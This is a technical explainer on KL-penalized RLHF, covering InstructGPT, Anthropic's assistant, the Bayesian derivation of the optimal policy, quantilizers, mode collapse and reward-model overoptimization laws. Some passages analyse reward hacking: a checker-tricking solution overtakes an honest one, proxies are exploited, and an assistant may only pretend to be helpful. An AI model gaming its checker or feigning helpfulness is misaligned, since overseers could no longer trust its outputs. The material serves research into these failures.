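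Adding pretraining text helped less when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the model trained with only the KL penalty scored 13.1, and the model also trained on pretraining text scored 15.2. The supervised baseline scored 15.8, so much of the loss may have happened before RL began.

The researchers tested whether a stronger KL penalty could be a simpler replacement for the pretraining term. They removed that term from the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training objective, used the original GPT-3 as the reference, and raised β in steps to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. At β = 2.0, offsetting one nat of divergence takes a reward gain equivalent to an 88% predicted preference. SQuADv2 and DROP scores still did not fully recover, and reward fell sharply. With the pretraining term, any γ of 20 or more restored both scores on the same model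 with a small drop in reward. Switching the reference between GPT-3 and the SFT model made little difference.

This is the most direct evidence from the period on whether the penalty preserves abilities, and it is unfavorable, probably because the KL term was averaged over responses to customers' prompts. Nearly half of those prompts asked for some kind of writing, while only 2.6% asked questions about a supplied text. The penalty could therefore keep the model close to GPT-3 on requests for stories while its reading comprehension deteriorated. The policy also started as an SFT model, so any damage fine-tuning had done to its performance on other kinds of prompt would have remained, however high β was.

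The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. Like SFT, it minimizes a forward KL, which grows large when the policy assigns very low probability to text in the pretraining data. The experiment changed both the coverage and the direction of the KL, so it cannot separate their effects. This limits the conclusion, because a KL penalty measured on a broader set of prompts might have preserved more pretrained behavior.

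### What came back with the abilities

Adding pretraining text to RL training also restored some of GPT-3's undesirable behavior. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods. In its standard question-and-answer format, the smallest GPT-3 model gave true answers 31% of the time. RL with the KL penalty raised this to 55%, and adding pretraining text lowered it to 30%. This drop was smaller in larger models, and for the largest the three figures were 28%, 76% and 71%.

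The results were similar on CrowS-Pairs, a test for social bias that measures how evenly a model divides its probability between two sentences that differ in, for example, a name associated with one ethnic group or another. An even split scores 1 bit, and complete certainty scores 0. GPT-3 scored 0.410, the RL model with only the KL penalty scored 0.326, and the model also trained on pretraining text scored 0.413. With pretraining text, the scores at both smaller model sizes also returned almost exactly to GPT-3's values. This is a crude measure of bias, but a good indication that the pretraining term restored specific behaviors of the pretrained model that the penalty alone had not preserved.

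The restoration depended on the prompt. When an instruction to be polite and unbiased came before each pair, GPT-3 scored 0.362 and the model with pretraining text scored 0.243, lower than the 0.270 of the model without it. One explanation is that a sentence with no instruction resembles pretraining text, where the second term keeps the model close to its pretrained behavior, while an instruction resembles the prompts used for RL. If so, a model can keep its pretrained behavior in some contexts but not others.

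RL also made the model more responsive to instructions of any kind. When asked to complete sentences respectfully, the largest InstructGPT model wrote less toxic text than GPT-3, scoring 0.196 against GPT-3's 0.233 on an automatic measure of toxicity. When asked to be as biased and offensive as possible, it wrote more toxic text, scoring 0.400 against 0.285. Without either instruction, the two models scored nearly the same. Labelers had prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness during training, and the model learned to follow both kinds of instruction.

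### Anthropic's assistant

Not every lab moved to an SFT reference. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters without a supervised stage, using only context distillation, which trains a model to behave as it would if given a certain prompt. They describe this as close to simple prompting, so their initial policy was nearer to the pretrained model than InstructGPT's was.

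They found that, for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. We would expect this mathematically for small changes. For example, moving a coin's probability of heads from 50% to 51% gives a divergence of 0.0002 nats, and moving it to 52% gives 0.0008. Doubling the change quadruples the divergence but, if heads is rewarded, only doubles the gain in expected reward.

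The relation also shows how sensitive the final distance is to β. Let $D$ be the divergence and suppose that the reward gained is exactly $a\sqrt{D}$. A penalized objective is then $a\sqrt{D} - \beta D$, which is highest at

$$D = \left(\frac{a}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

As long as the reward gained grows with the square root of the divergence, halving β would double that gain and quadruple the divergence. A modest change in β can therefore move the policy far from its reference.

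Bai and colleagues found that RL does not always reduce a model's abilities. Their small models got worse on standard tests after RL, but their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no solved examples and held steady when it did, even without pretraining text in the RL stage. They suspect that larger models forget less. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since InstructGPT lost abilities at 175 billion parameters. The two teams mostly used different tests, but on HellaSwag, which both used, Anthropic's larger models improved while InstructGPT without pretraining text in its RL stage got worse. Differences in the starting models, the prompts or the human feedback could explain the conflicting results.

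The choice of feedback strongly affected models' dispositions. Anthropic's workers found it far easier to provoke harmful replies from models trained only to be helpful than from models trained to be helpful and harmless.

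## The penalty read as Bayesian updating

Until 2022, researchers justified the KL penalty mostly by what went wrong without it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gave it a theoretical justification by showing that RL with the penalty approximates a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The same mathematics lets us calculate what an ideally trained policy would keep from its reference and how far a given β or KL budget would let it move.

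### The optimum without a penalty

With no penalty, training maximizes expected reward alone. The expected reward is an average of the rewards for all responses, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest reward. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the next one scores only slightly lower. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any division of probability among them is equally good.

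Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from faulty rewards and poor exploration. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had tried every possible response, the optimum would still be a model that writes the same thing every time.

Training can also collapse the policy further than the objective requires. Researchers trained a model without a KL penalty, giving it a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". It learned to repeat the word as often as possible, even though a single mention earned the full reward.

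Korbak and colleagues argue that a model's spread of probability is useful even for translation or summarization, where one might want only the single best output. The spread indicates how uncertain the model is, and some methods for improving answers depend on it, such as sampling several solutions and taking the most common result.

### Deriving the optimal policy

Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can be left out. The penalized objective is

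$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Both sums run over the same responses with the same weights. We can merge them and take out a factor of $-\beta$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, it can move inside the other logarithm:

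$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, but the denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $Z\pi^*(y)$ for the denominator gives

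$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^*)$$

$Z$ depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on the policy being trained. Maximizing $J$ is therefore the same as minimizing the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$. That divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Any other policy has a lower $J$, by exactly β times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

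The derivation involves two KL divergences that are easy to mix up. The penalty measures how far the policy is from the reference, which is usually where training starts. The last equation measures how far it is from $\pi^*$, the policy that training should reach. As Lambert points out, the equivalence holds only when the objective includes the penalty. At β = 0, $r/\beta$ is undefined and no such $\pi^*$ exists.

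### Prior, evidence and posterior

Bayes' rule says that the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same shape. Korbak and colleagues make the match exact at β = 1 by introducing a yes-or-no event $O$, such as "this response is inoffensive", and letting $e^{r(y)}$ be its probability given the response $y$. Rewards must then be zero or negative. If they have an upper limit, we can subtract it from all of them without changing $\pi^*$, because the constant cancels in $Z$. Then

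$$P(y \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid y)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{P(O)} = \frac{e^{r(y)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{Z} = \pi^*(y)$$

The ideal policy writes what the reference would have written, given that the response turned out to be inoffensive.

Suppose 5% of the reference's responses are offensive and we can identify them with certainty. The posterior assigns them zero probability and divides the probability of every other response by 0.95, so the inoffensive responses keep their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats. Sampling from the reference and discarding offensive responses would produce the same distribution without training.

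When β differs from 1, the evidence term becomes $(e^{r})^{1/\beta}$. At β = 0.5 this squares the evidence, as though two independent judges had given the same verdict. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 raises it to the fiftieth power. If two responses' rewards differ by 0.1, the reward model predicts that labelers will choose the better one 52.5% of the time. The update raises the relative probability of the better response by 11% at β = 1, but multiplies it by 148 at β = 0.02. Korbak and colleagues treat β as a scale that can be folded into the reward, which is mathematically correct. But a careful Bayesian would not count a 52.5% preference fifty times, so the Bayesian reading justifies the form of the objective better than it justifies the values of β that labs have used.

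At β = 1, the objective equals $\log P(O)$ minus the divergence from the posterior, so it can never exceed $\log P(O)$. Statisticians call such a quantity an evidence lower bound. Training to raise it is variational inference, the method of adjusting a computable distribution until it is as close as possible to a posterior that can't be computed.

Korbak and colleagues think the main practical benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Either step can fail, as cases from earlier sections show. In OpenAI's sign-error run, the target was terrible and training seems to have approximated it well. In Sequence Tutor, the Ψ and G algorithms had the same target but ended at different policies, so at least one of them approximated it poorly.

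### Whether the original distribution is worth keeping

The paper also questions whether RL is the right framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximizing reward without minimizing a divergence leads to collapse, while some non-RL methods that minimize a divergence work well. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RL with KL penalties succeeds because it minimizes a divergence.

Alignment researchers who discussed the argument disagreed about its premise. Some thought that a model should usually converge on one answer, because choosing at random is rarely best. They argued that if users want ten different drafts, the reward can include variety, and that keeping the model close to web text is a strange way to get it. On this view, the penalty is a useful hack that keeps the policy exploring and slows its change enough for the reward model to keep up. A well-tuned PPO run that changes the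 policy only a little might do the same without the penalty.

Others replied that this assumes people will eventually be able to reward the right thing. If nobody can reliably judge whether a model is telling the truth, staying near existing human text is one of the few protections against training on bad judgments. They also valued the Bayesian reading in its own right, because conditioning a model trained to predict text gives another predictor, whose behavior people may understand better than that of an agent built to maximize a score.

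Korbak's own answer was that it depends on what the model is for. Closeness to human text is only a means to an end for a decision-maker that acts in the world, but closeness to how people reason may be valuable in itself for a system that answers questions from human knowledge.

Even a perfect update leaves some ambiguity about what the model has become. The evidence "this response was helpful" fits both text by a helpful assistant and text by an assistant pretending to be helpful. If both kinds of text earn the same reward, the posterior keeps them in the same ratio as the reference policy.

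### A rare response takes over

How much of the reference survives depends on β, and the dependence can be abrupt. Suppose that a prompt has just three possible responses. The reference gives A a probability of 0.90, B 0.099 and C 0.001, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 5. At β = 1, the reweighted values are

$$0.90 \times e^0 = 0.900, \qquad 0.099 \times e^1 = 0.269, \qquad 0.001 \times e^5 = 0.148$$

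These sum to 1.318, and dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.68, 0.20 and 0.11. Repeating the calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0 nats |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.03 nats |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.5 nats |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 2.61 | 2.8 nats |
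| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 4.69 | 6.2 nats |

At β = 1 the policy still mostly behaves like the reference, but at β = 0.5 it almost always gives C, a response that the reference gave once in a thousand tries. Always choosing C requires a divergence of log(1000), or 6.9 nats. At β = 1 the penalty is therefore 6.9, which exceeds C's reward of 5, so always choosing C scores worse than matching the reference. At β = 0.5 the penalty is only 3.5, and always choosing C is nearly optimal.

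Halving β from 1 to 0.5 makes the divergence nearly thirteen times as large. Under the square-root relation that Bai and colleagues observed, it would only have quadrupled. That relation describes many small shifts in probability, whereas the change here comes mainly from a single rare response with a high reward. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not yet explain the square-root relation.

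An actual training run might not get that far. C turns up once in a thousand samples, and the algorithm does little to raise its probability until C or something like it has been sampled. So a policy may stay near its reference because training never found C, even though the penalty would have allowed the policy to move toward it.

### What a KL budget bounds

Without knowing the reward, we can still ask how likely a rare event could become within a KL budget of $K$ nats. Let the event be any set of responses, such as all those that contain a threat, and let the reference produce it with probability $p$ and the trained policy with probability $q$. Sort all responses into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't. Merging outcomes in this way can never increase a KL divergence, so

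$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; K$$

The first part becomes an equality when the policy changes how often the event happens and nothing else. Solving for the largest $q$ gives the highest probability that the budget allows:

| KL budget | Event with $p$ = 1 in 1,000 | Event with $p$ = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% |
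| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 41% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% |
| 13.8 nats | 100% | 100% |

Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target of 10 nats in their experiments on cheerful text. A budget that large would allow a behavior that appears in one in a million responses under the reference policy to appear in about three out of four. A budget of 0.1 nats would still allow it to become 12,000 times as common. These figures are worst cases, since something in the reward would have to favor the behavior, but the budget alone would not prevent such an increase.

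Averaging over prompts loosens the bound further. Suppose a one-in-a-million behavior becomes certain on 1% of prompts and nothing changes on the rest. The divergence is 13.8 nats on the affected prompts but only 0.14 nats averaged over all prompts.

This matters more for a budget than for a penalty with a fixed β. With a fixed β, the reward and the penalty are both averaged over prompts, so the optimal policy for each prompt is the $\pi^*$ for that prompt, and making the behavior certain still incurs a penalty of 13.8β wherever it occurs. A trainer who watches only the average divergence, or who adjusts β to hold it at a target, might not notice the change. An average of 10 nats allows 1,000 nats on 1% of prompts, which is enough to force a 217-token passage in which the reference gave each token a 1% chance.

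### Zero stays at zero

The formula for $\pi^*$ has one absolute guarantee. If the reference gives a response zero probability, multiplying by $e^{r/\beta}$ leaves it at zero, whatever the reward. A policy that gave such a response any probability would have infinite KL divergence from the reference.

This guarantee rules out almost nothing for a language model. The function that converts a network's scores into probabilities gives every token a positive value, so every string of tokens has some probability under the reference, however tiny.

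*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too, and concludes that the policy can't collapse into a deterministic one. The proof is correct, but that probability can be very small. In the example with three responses, A was formerly the answer nine times out of ten, but lowering β to 0.05 reduces its probability to about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, so in practice the model would never give it.

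### Quantilizers

A proposal from outside language modeling offers a firmer bound. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced Jessica Taylor's work on agents that optimize only to a limited degree. Its motivating example is a system that is told to make money on the stock market and might crash it, because its goal doesn't penalize crashes. Taylor proposed replacing such a maximizer with a quantilizer, which *when to use quantilization* defines as an agent that ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take.

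If that fraction is $f$, the quantilizer draws from a slice of the base distribution with total probability $f$, scaled up so that its probabilities total one. No action can therefore become more than $1/f$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm can't rise by more than a factor of $1/f$ either, even for a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure.

A quantilizer with $f$ = 1% multiplies the probability of any output by at most 100, so its KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed log(100), or 4.6 nats. A KL budget of 4.6 nats doesn't impose the same limit on every output, because it constrains only the average of the log of this factor. The quantilizer could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe to at most one in ten thousand, while a policy within the KL budget could raise it to 38%.

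In the three-response example, the top 1% of the reference's distribution by reward consists of all of C's 0.1% and 0.9% from B. The quantilizer chooses C 10% of the time and B the other 90%, for an expected reward of 1.4 and a divergence of about 2.4 nats. With nearly the same divergence, the best KL-penalized policy chooses C 44% of the time and has an expected reward of 2.4. The KL policy is better if C is as good as its reward suggests, but if C is a disaster that the reward fails to capture, the KL policy causes it more than four times as often.

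When rewards are bounded, the optimal KL-penalized policy multiplies each response's reference probability by at most $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, this cap is about 2.7 at β = 1, which is tighter than the cap in most quantilizers. At β = 0.02, it is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to offer any practical protection.

Some people have described KL-penalized RL as quantilization that the field adopted by accident, because outputs became incoherent without the penalty. Both methods optimize to a bounded degree from a distribution thought to be fairly safe. But a comment on *explained simply quantilizers* argues that the important part of Taylor's work was an optimality theorem, not regularization toward a safe policy. In the simplest setting, the theorem states that no policy with the same cap on how much it can multiply any action's base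 probability achieves higher expected utility than the quantilizer. That makes the quantilizer the best choice for someone who fears unknown harms and trusts the base distribution. KL-penalized RL has a different optimality property, the highest reward for a given average divergence, which doesn't address unknown harms.

Both methods also inherit any flaws in the base distribution. For example, a person who would crash the market one time in fifty is a poor base for a 1% quantilizer, because actions that crash the market could fill the entire top 1% it samples from.

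### Built to lose diversity

Korbak and colleagues credited the penalty with keeping a model's output varied. Three years later, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the same formula to argue nearly the opposite. They compared the probabilities of two responses under $\pi^*$, where $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

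If two responses are equally likely under the reference, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on β and the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which the researchers describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A policy that perfectly optimized this objective would give one answer, and improving the algorithm would not help, because the objective is the cause.

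If two responses earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference, for any positive β. This applies to any two correct answers when a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1. If one correct solution is much more likely than another under the reference, it remains so under the optimal policy, and lowering β does not change their ratio.

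When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which response leads. In one simulation, the researchers set up two good regions with rewards of 0.75 and 1, where the reference made the first about 6.7 times as likely as the second. The formula puts the switch at

$$\beta = \frac{1 - 0.75}{\log 6.7} \approx 0.132$$

and the trained policy did change its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Similarly, C overtakes A in the three-response example at β = 5/log(900), or 0.74.

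The problem remains if the direction of the KL is reversed. A forward-KL penalty has a different optimum, in which each response's probability is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$ for a constant $\Lambda$ larger than any reward, but responses with equal rewards still keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. The common belief that forward KL covers every good answer while reverse KL picks one comes from fitting simple distributions to complicated ones, and doesn't apply to a penalty added to a reward.

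GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, across a range of β values, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model had favored. Under the formula, equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, training reduced variety more than the objective required.

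*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes mode collapse, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning to do so effectively. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes are no longer reinforced more just for being common. The KL penalty can then keep the policy near its reference without also having to prevent collapse.

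GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy leaves the penalty in place and changes the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), finds the good response $z$ that the reference considers most likely. It then gives every other good response $y$ a reward of

$$r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The bonus exactly cancels the reference's preference for $z$, so all good responses become equally likely under the optimum. In many runs on the number task, the model then produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. Results on open-ended chat were less clear. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a standard algorithm, barely changed the average number of distinct kinds of answer, from 4.01 to 3.96. MARA raised it to between 4.14 and 4.62, with a standard error of about 0.25. However, a measure of diversity in meaning fell slightly under every method.

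The KL penalty keeps equally good answers in the same proportions as in the reference policy. This is a nuisance for someone looking for new proofs or new drugs, but it is the penalty's most useful property for someone who hopes to preserve human habits. Without the penalty, a policy could drift to any mixture of top-scoring answers without losing reward. Even a very small positive β makes the optimum unique, and in that optimum the top-scoring answers keep the reference's proportions.

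Suppose that only two responses to a prompt pass a test, an honest solution and one that tricks the checker, and that the honest one is 99 times as likely under the reference policy. The KL-penalized optimum keeps that ratio if both earn exactly the same reward. If the trick earns 4.6β more, the two become equally likely. That difference is 0.09 units of reward at β = 0.02 and 0.005 at β = 0.001. MARA would make them equally likely even with equal rewards.

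## Imperfect rewards under a KL penalty

The formula for the optimal policy takes the reward as given, but some of a reward model's scores are wrong, so training favors overrated responses as well as good ones. Past some point, the true reward falls as the measured reward rises, which researchers call overoptimization. The usual argument for the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy from reaching that point. An OpenAI experiment and later theorems suggest that it does so less reliably than this argument requires.

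### A reward model in place of people

Studying overoptimization requires knowing the true reward at every stage of training, and collecting human judgments each time would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

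Some experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, mostly with no KL penalty. Others used best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the initial policy and keeps the one that the proxy reward model scores highest. Best-of-$n$ needs no training, and its KL divergence from the initial policy depends only on $n$ and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 6 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

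One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100, it was a sentence about the swirling air of a tornado, with scores of 0.90 and −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55.

So the gold model rated the pothole above the sponge. Because the gold model is only another reward model, the experiment can't capture the errors people make when they judge responses, or the difference between what they choose and what they want.

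### The shape of overoptimization

Single prompts are erratic, but the average gold score over many prompts rose smoothly, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here β is a fitted number that describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce the gains, and it is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The initial policy scores zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score.

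The RL law peaks where its derivative is zero, at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The score returns to zero at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, where $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Under this law, a run that peaked at 20 nats would lose all its gains by about 148 nats. For best-of-n, the score returns to zero at only four times the KL divergence of its peak.

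The best-of-n law is better supported. The researchers chose it from data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to $n$ = 60,000. They settled on the RL law after trying several alternatives, and it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

In the RL runs, larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α, so the gold score reached a higher peak at a larger KL divergence. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence. These were GPT-3 models, and the specific sizes and thresholds are now dated, but the same rise and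 fall in gold score has been found repeatedly since.

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions with a mean of zero. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score $u$ is then

$$u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

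With equal variances, a response with a proxy score of 4 has a true reward of 2 on average. The proxy score is exaggerated, but a higher score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. They had seen policies in this setting write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

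The law also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels would help. Suppose the researchers retrain the proxy $k$ times along the way, the coefficients stay the same, and the distances add up. Each round then covers $d/k$, and the final score rises by $\beta d \log k$. At the distance of the original peak, three rounds would roughly double the score. The paper doesn't test this calculation.

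### A penalty that acts like early stopping

In one comparison, with the policy and proxy both at 1.2 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty did not lead training toward better responses than an unpenalized run gave at the same divergence. Each penalized run followed the same curve and settled somewhere along it. The researchers could have reached the same gold score by stopping an unpenalized run at that point.

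The penalty raised the proxy score for a given divergence, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts, but in this experiment the true reward did not rise with it. The gap between proxy and true reward was therefore wider with the penalty than without it, so the researchers left the penalty out of their other runs.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that its finding that a KL penalty affects the gold score much like early stopping could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also slows the policy's movement, so even the runs without a penalty were restrained. The finding covers only the gold score. Two policies can have the same divergence and gold score but have moved in different directions, so we can't conclude that early stopping and a penalty preserve the same behavior. If the equivalence does hold more widely, though, we can infer little from the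 presence of a KL term about how close a model stayed to its reference, because a short run without one could stay closer than a long run with a weak one.

Without a KL penalty, training has to be stopped at the right time. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares PPO with and without the penalty. With an ordinary reward model, the policy trained with the penalty did much better, while the one trained without it ended at a high divergence and performed poorly. With a reward model built to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses, the policy did better without the penalty. These results fit the early-stopping account, since a run without a penalty can go too far. They also suggest that the penalty compensates for a defect in the reward that could be repaired directly.

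The effect of a given KL divergence also depends on the optimization method and the model. Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares model sizes under an objective that rewarded entropy instead of closeness to a reference. Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without immediate collapse, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized at similar divergences, so a KL budget that is safe for one model may be too large for another.

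### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, then trains the policy so that this implied reward predicts which response people chose. There is no separate proxy to exploit, so one might expect no overoptimization.

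Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimization in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used each method, with seven values of β, to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the results against the summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and with a weak KL constraint they often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

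Gao and colleagues' RL law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well as the RL law did. The hump is therefore much better established than the RL law's logarithm.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the DPO loss constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference makes A and B equally likely. The data contains two comparisons between A and B, with one win each, and nobody has rated C. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability, whether that is half each or almost nothing each, with the rest going to C. The reference policy appears in the loss, but it constrains only the ratios between responses that people compared. An explicit KL penalty on the policy's own samples would have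 increased as C took up most of the probability.

### How far a dataset lets a policy go

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons delayed overoptimization but could not fit a clean law to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a policy within $K$ nats of the reference picks responses using what it can learn from $M$ comparisons. A standard inequality bounds its gain in true reward, for any positive number $s$:

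$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{s} + \frac{1}{s}\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{s(R-\mu)}\big] \;=\; \frac{K}{s} + \frac{s\sigma^2}{2}$$

where $R$ is the true reward of a response and $\mu$ its mean. The right-hand side is smallest at $s = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Ten nats can therefore buy at most 4.5 standard deviations of true reward. This explains the square root in the earlier laws.

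The amount of data also limits the gain, which can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A KL budget much larger than the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons therefore adds a risk of overoptimization without increasing the gain. If we ignore $p$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies only about doubling the KL budget.

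To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation. Plain $\log M$ fit essentially as well, at 99.0%, but $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3%. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from pools of 8,192 samples per prompt instead of training policies. This keeps the divergence below about 9 nats, which is small compared with long RL runs.

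### Heavy and light tails

The inequality above gives a bound only if the average of $e^{s(R-\mu)}$ is finite for some positive $s$. It is finite when $R$ is normally distributed, but for some other distributions it is infinite for every positive $s$, so the inequality gives no bound. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no such bound exists for rewards of this kind.

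They write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error. What matters is how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

which means that the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A light-tailed distribution shrinks at least exponentially. If the probability of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-2}$, a value above 100 turns up once in 10,000 draws. If it is $e^{-x}$, the probability of such a value is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed quantity.

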